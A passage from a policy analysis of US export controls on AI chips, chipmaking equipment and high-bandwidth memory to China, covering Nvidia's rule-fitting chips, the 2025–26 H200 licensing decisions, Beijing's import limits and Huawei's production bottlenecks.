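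A benchmark score measures one copy of one finished model. Producing that model takes only part of a developer's compute, and a determined company can reserve that much even when chips are scarce. Suppose an American developer uses a tenth of its compute for three months on its main training run. A Chinese rival with a tenth of the chips could match the run by using all of them for the same three months, but it would have none left for testing new ideas or answering customers' questions. If it instead used fewer chips and let the run take longer, the model would be out of date sooner after its release.

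According to Epoch AI's *keeping up with the gpts*, a developer with little compute finds it harder to run experiments, train bigger models and serve many users. Running fewer experiments may do the most harm over time. A developer has to try an idea on small models, repeat the test at larger sizes and drop most of what it tried. With fewer chips, it tests fewer ideas or tests them on models too small to give reliable results. It can use other people's discoveries, as Chinese developers have done, but it will seldom be the first to make them. Parrack argues that this handicap will matter more as AI systems take over research work, because extra chips will then run more AI researchers as well as more experiments.

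Serving users is a separate problem, which concentrating computing power doesn't solve. Efficient design helps. CAISI found that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. But a low price per task doesn't create more capacity. If two countries have equally good models but one runs ten times as many copies, measuring the lag in months won't show the difference. The lag therefore understates the American advantage if what matters is how much work AI does in an economy or an army.

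The shortage also slows development indirectly. In reinforcement learning, a model must make many attempts at each practice problem. Generating those attempts uses the same kind of computing as serving customers, so the two compete for chips. If MiniMax devotes more of its compute to reinforcement learning, as it plans to, it will have less for everything else unless it gets more chips.

### Why controls take years to show

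A ban on sales doesn't remove the chips a country already has. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. Buyers who expect a ban also stock up before it takes effect, so announcing one can briefly increase the country's supply.

By this formula, the effect builds slowly. Suppose China's compute stopped growing while America's continued to grow 4.5-fold a year, and the two countries shared algorithms. The lag would not change at first, but it would be about three and a half months longer after six months and about seven months longer after a year. No real restriction is that complete, because China makes its own chips and obtains others through gaps in the rules.

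More time passes between a shortage of chips and a weaker model, because the operator has to install the chips and the developer has to design, train and test the model. Cottier and Bye assumed that a data center opens about four months after Huawei sells the chips, and MiniMax began designing M4 a year before its release. Chip restrictions imposed today might therefore not show up clearly in Chinese models for a year or two.

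Restrictions on chipmaking tools take even longer to slow AI development. SMIC keeps the machines it already has, and the new ones it cannot buy would have taken time to reach full production. The 2019 decision to keep EUV lithography out of China had little effect on Chinese AI at first, because Huawei could still buy chips from TSMC and other developers could buy from Nvidia. In 2026, it is a major reason Huawei cannot make enough chips for its customers.

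These delays cause mistakes on both sides of the debate. A strong Chinese model released in 2026 is weak evidence about a restriction imposed that year, because its developers probably obtained most of their chips earlier. Defenders of the restrictions can always reply that the effect is still to come, so they should say when they expect it and how large it will be. The same delay applies when Washington loosens its rules. H200s sold under the licenses that Trump announced in December 2025 would help Chinese developers for years, even if a later president ended the sales.

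### Would the lag be shorter without controls?

Nobody can tell from the measured lag how much of it the controls caused, because nobody can observe how large it would have been without them. The lag also cannot be compared with its size before the controls, because ECI data begin in January 2023, three months after the first sweeping restrictions. It shrank from 14 months in 2024 to about half that in 2026, while the rules generally became tighter. But over that period Chinese companies also invested more, reasoning models changed the whole industry's methods, and distillation spread. The trend alone is equally compatible with the controls having failed or having kept China from catching up entirely.

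Comparisons with other developers give limited evidence of how much compute matters. Access to chips is clearly not enough without money and people. Europe's best-known AI company, Mistral, can buy Nvidia chips freely, but by Epoch AI's rule, its Medium 3.5 model was about 13 months behind the frontier when it came out in April 2026, far behind the best Chinese models. A large stock of chips is not enough either. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a higher ECI score than the latest models from Meta and from xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, the owner of the world's largest AI data center. The margins are within the range of error, but both companies have far more compute than Moonshot. However, no developer as short of chips as the Chinese ones has led the ECI, so reaching the frontier may still require plenty of compute.

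The best direct evidence comes from inside two Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot who expect the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if the company loses all its overseas compute. The new US rule on remote access, in force since November 19, targets that overseas compute. The same article reports that Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because of stronger safeguards against distillation. The new rule could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of GLM-5.5's size. Z.AI says it performs like much larger models.

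These accounts come from anonymous sources, and the one about Moonshot is a forecast of what would happen if it lost access completely. A longer interval between releases is also different from a longer lag behind the frontier. If each new model arrived as close to the frontier as before, doubling the interval from six months to 12 would add about three months to the average age of Moonshot's best model. Releases from Alibaba or DeepSeek could fill some of the gap, but losing half of Moonshot's releases would still matter because it made the best Chinese model of the summer.

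The formula gives a smaller effect for the country as a whole. Pilz and Khan's compute ratio rises from 8.1 to about 11 when they leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Losing all of these chips would therefore add about one and a half months to the lag if algorithms are shared, or about two and a half months if they are not. Moonshot's forecast may still be consistent with this estimate, because some companies depend on rented chips more than the average, and a developer that loses a cluster in the middle of a project also loses time moving elsewhere.

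A similar calculation gives a rough estimate of the controls' total effect. If Chinese companies could buy freely and the compute ratio fell from ten to five, the lag with shared algorithms would fall by about three months. If the ratio fell to three, it would fall by five or six. The formula predicts a longer lag than the real one, so it probably exaggerates this effect too. Scaling the results down in proportion suggests that the controls account for roughly two to four of the seven months. That range is not a measurement, because it depends on guesses about how much Chinese companies would have spent.

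Removing controls would also affect how much Chinese companies rely on copying American models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's capabilities into those it develops with its own compute, people and data and those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other channels. They ask how the lag would change if American developers slowed down, but their distinction also applies to removing chip controls. If Chinese companies had more chips, they would have less need to distill American models, so some of the gain would replace capability they already get by copying. Tighter chip controls make copying more valuable.

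The next year will provide a better test than the last four. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so its usual schedule would bring a successor around January 2027. A delay of many months would support the forecast that overseas chips are essential to its work. But American companies have been tightening their defenses against distillation while Washington has been restricting rented chips, and the delay alone would not show how much each had contributed.

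## Restrictions on selling AI chips to China

In October 2022 the United States began requiring a license to sell certain AI chips to China, and it has since changed four times which chips need one. Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips that fall just under the limits for needing a license.

### How a chip rule works

BIS rates a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which combines its speed with the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

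TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

A chip can perform roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Multiplying speed by bit length cancels out this difference, so a manufacturer can't lower a chip's rating by quoting its speed in a different format. If two formats give different results, the higher result counts.

Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, so its TPP is the same. Nvidia disabled much of that processor for the H20, which reduced its TPP to 296 × 8 = 2,368.

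BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimeters. Without it, a company could split a powerful processor into smaller ones, each below the TPP limit, and connect them. A chip with a fifth of the H100's silicon would have a TPP of about 3,200 but the same performance density as the H100.

| Chip | TPP | Processor area (mm²) | Performance density |
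|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |

Under the thresholds that BIS adopted in October 2023, a data center chip needs a license for China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. For a weaker group of chips, the seller had to at least notify BIS in advance. This group includes chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 falls just outside this group because its TPP is 1.3% below 2,400 and its density is slightly below 3.2.

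These measures leave out memory bandwidth, which is why the H20 could score low on them and still be very good at running finished models. They also apply to one chip at a time, while developers use thousands together, so a buyer can make up for weaker chips by ordering more.

### Chips designed to fit the rules

The October 2022 rule required a license only for chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a connection speed to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, then its standard AI chip, had a TPP of 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600. Nvidia reduced the connection speed to 400, kept the TPP the same, and sold the chip in China as the A800. It made the same change to the H100 to produce the H800, which DeepSeek later used to train V3.

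BIS took a year to respond. In October 2023 it dropped the connection speed test, so slower links no longer exempted a chip, and added a performance density test. Nvidia then designed the H20. This was a much bigger concession than the A800 or H800, though people often describe all three as evasion. The H800 had the same arithmetic performance for AI as the H100, while the H20 had 85% less. The 2022 rule was poorly designed, but its replacement did reduce what Nvidia could sell for training.

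President Biden's last chip rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, came out a week before he left office in January 2025 and dealt mostly with countries other than China. It would have required licenses to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with broad exemptions for 18 close allies and caps on sales to most other countries. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, so the caps never took effect.

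By then the administration had already stopped sales of the H20 by telling Nvidia in April 2025 that the chip now needed a license. It cited the chip's memory and connection speeds but did not change the published thresholds. In July it promised to grant the licenses, and in August Trump announced that the government would take 15% of the revenue. But by October Chinese regulators had banned purchases of both the H20 and the RTX 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). Its publisher, the Institute for Progress (IFP), is a Washington think tank that opposes selling advanced chips to China.

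### The B30A and the H200

The administration next had to decide whether to let China buy a much better chip. Nvidia proposed the B30A, a reduced version of the B300 from its newest generation, Blackwell. The B300 has two processors and eight stacks of memory. The B30A would have had half of each, with half the performance at about half the price. In August 2025 Trump had suggested that he might allow a Blackwell chip reduced by 30% to 50%.

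Halving a chip's performance is a real restriction per chip, but it hardly matters to a company building a large cluster, because two half-strength chips at half the price each do about the same work as one full-strength chip. IFP estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s.

IFP also estimated how sales to China would affect each country's total supply. It assumed that in 2026 American companies would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Chinese companies 167,000. It also assumed that US customers would get three-quarters of the American chips that did not go to China, and customers in partner countries the rest. With no exports and no smuggling, US customers would get 5.17 million, 31 times the Chinese total. IFP then varied the share of American chips reaching China across nine scenarios. In some, manufacturers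 could expand production to serve China (elastic supply), while in others each chip for China meant one fewer for everyone else (inelastic supply).

| Scenario for 2026 | US advantage in newly made compute |
|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 times |
| No exports, but China smuggles in 4% of American output | 11.2 to 11.7 times |
| Nvidia sells B30As on the scale of its pre-2022 business in China, elastic supply | 4.0 times |
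| Most aggressive sales, by all American chip companies | China ahead by 1.1 times |

The starting ratio of 31 depends heavily on the estimate of Chinese chip production, which is small and uncertain. If Chinese companies made twice as many chips as IFP assumed, the ratio would fall to about 15. With B30A sales, the same doubling would lower the ratio only from 4.0 to about 3.5, because most of China's new compute would come from Nvidia. All these ratios count one year's production, so they aren't comparable with the ratio of about ten for the compute that leading developers already have.

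Trump turned down sales of the B30A to China in November 2025. On December 8 he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the United States taking 25%. The H200 belongs to Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, and many people took the decision for a modest concession.

IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published the day before the announcement, argued that the H200 was still close to the best. Eighteen of the 20 most powerful publicly documented computing clusters ran mainly on Hopper chips. The H200 had 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C, and Huawei did not plan to match the H200 until late 2027.

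IFP's main finding was that Chinese developers could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American Blackwell clusters for about 50% more money. An H200 is slower than a Blackwell B300 but cheaper, and it delivers about 70% as much 8-bit computing per dollar. The two chips are nearly equal on many tasks when running finished models, though Blackwell has up to a fivefold advantage on the work that suits it best. IFP expected Beijing to subsidize part of the extra cost. A larger cluster of older chips also uses more electricity, which China can supply more easily than the United States.

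The 50% figure holds only if developers continue to train with 8-bit numbers. Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the B300 does three times as fast, but Hopper chips such as the H200 can't. If developers learned to train frontier models with 4-bit numbers, an H200 cluster would cost five times as much as a B300 cluster with the same computing power. IFP knew of no developer doing this at scale in December 2025. The extra cost of using H200s will also grow as Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, replaces Blackwell in American data centers.

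For the H200, IFP reran its nine scenarios with three changed assumptions: each dollar would buy China 70% as much compute as it would with B30As, Beijing would offer smaller subsidies of at most $15 billion, and some smuggling of Blackwells would continue. Unlimited sales would cut the American advantage in new compute from at least 21 times to between 1.3 and 4.0 times, or to between 2.1 and 6.7 times if American developers used 4-bit arithmetic. These estimates depend heavily on the assumption of unlimited sales, which the administration never proposed to allow.

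### The terms of January 2026

In mid-January 2026, BIS issued a rule that it would consider license applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It had previously presumed that it would refuse them. The H200 is well within the limits, and AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, also qualifies. The new TPP limit was almost nine times the TPP of the H20, whose sale to China the same administration had stopped nine months earlier.

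The rule limited shipments of a chip to China to half the volume shipped to American customers, and exporters had to show that the sales would not leave Americans short. Chinese buyers needed procedures for screening their own customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips' performance and security. The testing requirement made it easier for the government to collect its 25%. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the H200s come from Taiwan, so the government could charge an import tariff when they entered the country for testing on their way to China.

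Congress tried to take back some control over chip exports. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act, a chip licensing bill, on January 21, despite opposition from inside the White House. The bill would write the existing performance limits into law and give Congress the final say over sales of more powerful chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*.

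### From license to delivery

For most of 2026 the public knew little about which chip sales to China the US government had licensed. On November 19, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under export control law to publish the records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) put the requested sales at 3.4 million chips and the approvals at more than 879,000. According to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), the approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

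Both sides of the debate could cite the records. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) quotes Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, who thought that approving about one chip in four showed the process was working. Chris McGuire, a former US official, found it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some joined the list only after BIS had approved their licenses. Every application listed the risk of diversion as "low", including those naming two intermediaries that Mast suspects are fronts for smugglers.

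An approval isn't a delivery, and very few of these chips seem to have reached Chinese data centers.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to sell | 3.4 million |
| Washington approved by May 2026 | 879,868 |
| H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| H200s that several large Chinese companies received | about 10,000 each |

Beijing was the main obstacle to sales of Nvidia's H200 chips in China. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that in mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. A month later, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Reuters, 2026) described deliveries of about 10,000 chips each to ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally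 reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Chinese officials were approving imports individually, and that most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter for its report of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At that total, 600,000 H200s would have cost $4,000 each, a small fraction of the normal price. Nvidia may not yet have counted the stored chips as sales, some may have come from other sellers, or the 600,000 figure may be wrong. At an assumed price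 of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, which is consistent with reports of several companies having 10,000 each.

Eighty thousand H200s would add about 3% to the total compute available to China, which ChinaTalk estimates at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That would shorten China's lag by about a week at most, according to the formula that relates compute to delay. Delivering everything Washington approved would shorten it by one to two months. If Washington had approved all 3.4 million chips and Beijing had let them in, the lag would have shrunk by roughly four to six months, most of the current lag. The number of H200s China receives therefore matters far more than whether selling them is legal.

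Chinese companies wanted more chips. The price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan (about $850,000). In October, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the three companies had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, Nvidia's latest chip to comply with the export rules. Nvidia designed it for powerful desktop computers, but *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies want it mainly for running models. They will probably get few of them. One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia had told partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they had asked for, with commercial deliveries starting in early 2027.

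Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt on November 17 without giving a reason or saying whether it was permanent. The day before, BIS had issued its rule on Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad.

### The case for selling older chips

The administration and Nvidia have defended these sales partly on the grounds of revenue. When Trump announced the H200 decision, he said it would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. The direct benefit to taxpayers has been small so far, at $600 million (a quarter of $2.4 billion). Nvidia has lost much more than that from the restrictions.

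The more interesting argument for selling chips to China is that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to sell them enough chips to get them "addicted" to that technology while keeping the best chips back. Moving software from CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to Huawei's chips is slow and expensive. Each sale Nvidia makes also deprives Huawei of money and of customers who would find the faults in its products. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, complained that the restrictions had cut the company's share of China's market for AI data center chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. On this view, a total ban gives Huawei a protected home market, which it will eventually use to compete with Nvidia everywhere else.

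IFP replied that China would buy Nvidia chips while building its own. Huawei can't make enough chips for its existing customers, so an H200 goes into a data center that would otherwise have waited for chips or gone without, rather than displacing a Huawei chip. Beijing can also guarantee demand for Huawei's chips by ordering companies to buy them, whatever Nvidia is allowed to sell.

Events in 2026 support most of this reply. Huawei postponed its exports, which suggests that it wasn't losing sales to Nvidia. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies they could buy a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should give priority to Chinese chips for running models. The government was allowing American chips for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and reserving the rest of the market for Chinese manufacturers.

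But IFP also made an important error in expecting Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia chips to be short-lived or to shrink. It reasoned that China needed the compute too badly, and noted that Beijing had imposed no restrictions on the H200. Beijing then kept out most of the H200s that Washington approved. This partly supports the dependence argument, because Chinese leaders would have had little reason to give up compute that their companies badly wanted if they thought buying from Nvidia carried no risk to their own chip industry.

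Beijing's refusal also shows why the policy is hard to carry out. American officials said openly that they wanted China to become dependent, and China can respond by accepting only the chips it needs to keep its best developers going. The dependence argument was stronger before China saw Nvidia as a danger, a change the restrictions helped cause. Selling older chips might still slow the move away from CUDA among developers who are allowed to buy them, but it is unlikely to slow Huawei while Huawei sells everything it can make.

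### What the reversals cost

Denying China chips and making it dependent on American ones are opposite policies, but both take years to work. A shortage of chips takes a year or two to show up clearly in models. Dependence takes at least as long, because it grows as developers write more software for one supplier's chips. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Washington stopped sales of the H20, allowed them again and then opened the way to sales of a chip almost seven times as powerful. No version of the policy lasted long enough for anyone to see its effect on Chinese models.

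The reversals have done more damage to the policy of dependence. Washington cut off the H20 with a notice to one company, and Chinese officials deciding whether to rely on Nvidia have to assume that Washington could do the same with the H200. That assumption looks sensible after Nvidia's unexplained halt in November. Customers need a reliable supply before they will depend on a country's chips, and the United States has given Chinese companies strong reasons to treat Nvidia as a temporary supplier.

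It is less clear that uncertainty damages the policy of denying chips to China, because it has sometimes kept them out. In 2025 Chinese companies showed little interest in the RTX 6000D, partly because they hoped Washington would soon allow a better chip. They ordered a similar chip in huge numbers only after that hope had faded, and lost a year of purchases by waiting. But uncertainty also encourages companies to stockpile while sales are allowed, and it gives Nvidia and Beijing a reason to keep lobbying for another change.

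The reversals have also left the most important restriction in place. Washington has never licensed full-strength Blackwell chips for China, and every change since 2022 has concerned less powerful chips. The policy is therefore steadier than the headlines suggest, though less so if IFP is right that enough of these weaker chips can do the same work as the best ones.

Washington was also lucky in 2026. It approved enough chips to increase China's compute by almost a third, but Beijing kept most of them out. About 600,000 H200s are reportedly a short drive from the mainland. Beijing could let them in whenever it decides that it needs the compute more than it fears depending on American chips, and Washington would have little say.

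Legislation such as the AI Overwatch Act would make it harder for a president to trade the limits away, but also harder to fix mistakes in them. BIS took a year to correct the 2022 connection speed loophole even though it could rewrite its own rule, and Congress would probably have taken longer. A law that set the level of protection but let BIS update the technical measures would avoid some of that problem, provided Congress could specify the level it wanted.

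## Restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory

Refusing to sell chips to China works only as long as China can't make good substitutes. To make them, it needs chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and it still depends on foreign companies for the best of both. In his Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) says tools may be the most important export-control issue. Finished chips give China computing power now, while tools would let it build its own chip industry and eventually compete abroad.

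The chip controls are also effective mostly because of the tool controls. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 study for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. If SMIC had TSMC's machines, those H200s would matter much less, and Washington would have little left to withhold.

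### What SMIC does without EUV

The finest line a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

line width = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k is a factor that engineers struggle to reduce much below 0.28. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and have an aperture of 1.35, because a film of water sits between the lens and the silicon (hence "immersion" lithography). They can print lines about 40 nanometers wide. Standard EUV machines use 13.5-nanometer light and have an aperture of 0.33, so they can print lines about 11 nanometers wide.

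The finest wires in a 7-nanometer chip are about 20 nanometers wide, because the "7" is the name of a generation, not a measurement. An EUV machine can print them in one exposure, but a DUV machine needs at least two, with the second printing lines in the gaps between the first, and the finest layers need even more. A layer that needs four exposures takes about four times as long to print as a layer that needs one, so SMIC gets fewer wafers from each machine. If every extra step ruined 1% of the chips, 30 extra steps would ruin about a quarter of them.

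In July 2025, Epoch AI put SMIC's reported yield (the share of chips that work) at below 50% for its 7-nanometer process, against 90% for TSMC. AI chips suffer most because they are big. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, the chance that a processor escapes them all shrinks exponentially with its area:

yield = e^(−defect density × area)

A later Epoch AI study of Huawei uses this relationship to compare a phone processor with a very large AI processor. It assumes that 70% of the phone processors work. The same defect density gives these yields for the processors in Huawei's AI chips:

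| Processor | Area (mm²) | Share that work |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 | 70% (assumed) |
| Each of the two in the Ascend 950 (2026) | 400 | 35% |
| Each of the two in the Ascend 910C (2025) | 665 | 18% |
| Near the largest size a machine can print | 800 | 12% |

This probably explains why Huawei made the processors in its 2026 chip smaller. McGuire noticed that the new chip had weaker specifications than the old one and took this as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling. Epoch AI's explanation is compatible with his, but it suggests that the smaller processors were a sensible way to get more working chips out of a poor process.

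SMIC's process also limits how many transistors fit on a chip. Its densest process in mass production fits 113 million per square millimeter, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%, and Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at the equivalent of 5 to 7 nanometers until at least 2030. SMIC could raise density further with DUV, but each increase would need more exposures and cost more. TSMC is improving its processes too, so its twofold advantage in density should last.

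The lack of EUV has done less to limit the number of chips China can make. The Netherlands never stopped selling China older DUV machines, and Chinese chipmakers bought them in huge quantities. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, according to Moolenaar's House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In the SemiAnalysis article *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected SMIC to be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers or finer by the end of 2026. They calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of AI processors a year for Huawei if it used all of its advanced capacity for them.

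Huawei also received nearly three million processors from Sophgo, a Chinese design company that had ordered them from TSMC in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues think Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without these processors.

### The memory bottleneck

HBM is a stack of memory chips, each thinned to a few hundredths of a millimeter and connected by copper wires that run vertically through the stack. CXMT makes good ordinary memory chips, and SemiAnalysis estimates that it is only a couple of years behind the leaders, but it has much less experience stacking them.

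BIS announced controls on selling HBM to China on December 2, 2024, and gave companies until December 31 to comply. The press had already been reporting the plan for months. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung, which had failed to win much business from Western AI chip companies, shipped seven million stacks to China that month. They estimate China's total stockpile at 13 million stacks. The early announcement left Huawei with roughly two years' supply, enough for about 1.6 million of its 910C chips, which need eight stacks each.

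Even so, the controls now seem to be limiting Huawei's production. In the 2025 trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM restrictions but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for every processor SMIC could supply, but only about 300,000 if it had to rely on CXMT. The higher figure overstates what Huawei would make without controls, because five million chips would need 40 million HBM stacks and all three foreign suppliers have warned that they can't meet demand in 2026. But Huawei would surely get some of their memory if it could bid for it.

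CXMT's progress will determine how long the bottleneck lasts. SemiAnalysis forecasts that the company will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to blacklist it, but the Biden administration did not. It can still buy leading equipment for the vertical wiring in HBM from Japan.

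American chip sales also undercut the memory controls. McGuire points out that the H200 contains a type of HBM that the United States bars companies from selling to China separately. Each H200 that reaches a Chinese data center brings 141 gigabytes of memory that China can't yet make in volume.

### How far Huawei is behind Nvidia

In a September 2026 study, Epoch AI worked out where Huawei will get the memory for each chip and used this to estimate how much computing power the company can produce. The central estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips.

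| Huawei chip | Source of its memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Samsung stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, four times as many as Huawei, and each is on average almost seven times as powerful. Huawei's chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much computing power. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei, it reaches only 6% of Nvidia's output.

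The figure for smuggled memory is very rough. Epoch AI derived it from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of smuggling HBM, and calls the result speculative. It hardly affects the total for 2026, but Huawei's sources of memory matter more from 2027 because the stockpile should be gone by then. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI breaks this gap into two parts, the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte:

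- 2026: 73 times as much memory × 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 times as much memory × 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte ≈ 100

CXMT's expansion therefore greatly eases the memory shortage, but much of the gain disappears because Nvidia's processors improve far faster. The HBM controls matter most in the next two years, and the EUV ban matters more after that. The 2028 figures also depend on how much memory Nvidia puts in its Rubin Ultra chip, which is still undecided.

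More smuggling would help Huawei, but not enough to match Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, which would cost more than $40 billion, it would produce about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, with China expanding its HBM capacity 18-fold, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That is 14 to 20 times its 2026 output, but Nvidia should be making nearly 100 million a year by 2028.

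Somala and Bye (2026) conclude in the study summary *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will probably stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030 in both chip performance and total output. Huawei's Ascend 950 has half the 8-bit arithmetic power of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei's first chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024, is due in late 2028.

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic power. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, the total memory bandwidth of its 2028 output would be 3.2% of Nvidia's, about three times the equivalent figure for arithmetic power. Like the H20, Huawei's chips are therefore more useful for running models than for training them.

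### Huawei's plan to catch up

Huawei, which doesn't claim that its chips are as good as Nvidia's, plans to put more silicon in each chip, connect more chips together and improve the software. In September 2026 it presented a faster version of its roadmap, which aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations. SMIC can deliver very little of that improvement through denser transistors, so Huawei needs other methods.

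The simplest option is to build bigger packages, with more or larger processors side by side. China is good at packaging because foreign companies have outsourced this work there for decades. But bigger processors have lower yields, and one faulty part can ruin an expensive package. TSMC is also enlarging its packages, and plans to go from 5.5 times the largest area a machine can print at once in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

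Huawei is also redesigning its chips to calculate using numbers with fewer bits, as Nvidia has done with Blackwell. A circuit that multiplies 4-bit numbers takes up less silicon than one for 8-bit numbers, so more circuits fit on the same chip. Models often run well this way, but rounding errors make training harder, so a nominal sevenfold gain will be smaller for some work.

Huawei hopes eventually to stack processors, a design it calls LogicFolding. Two layers give nearly twice as many transistors in the same area, and signals travel shorter distances. Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimeter and uses 41% less power. Its engineers will practice on phone chips for years before the first folded AI chip in 2030, because phone chips are small and run cool. At the yields in the table above, about half of the pairs of phone processors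 would work, compared with one or two in a hundred pairs of the largest AI processors. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its processors in 2028. They would have nearly four times as many transistors per square millimeter as Huawei's chips of that year.

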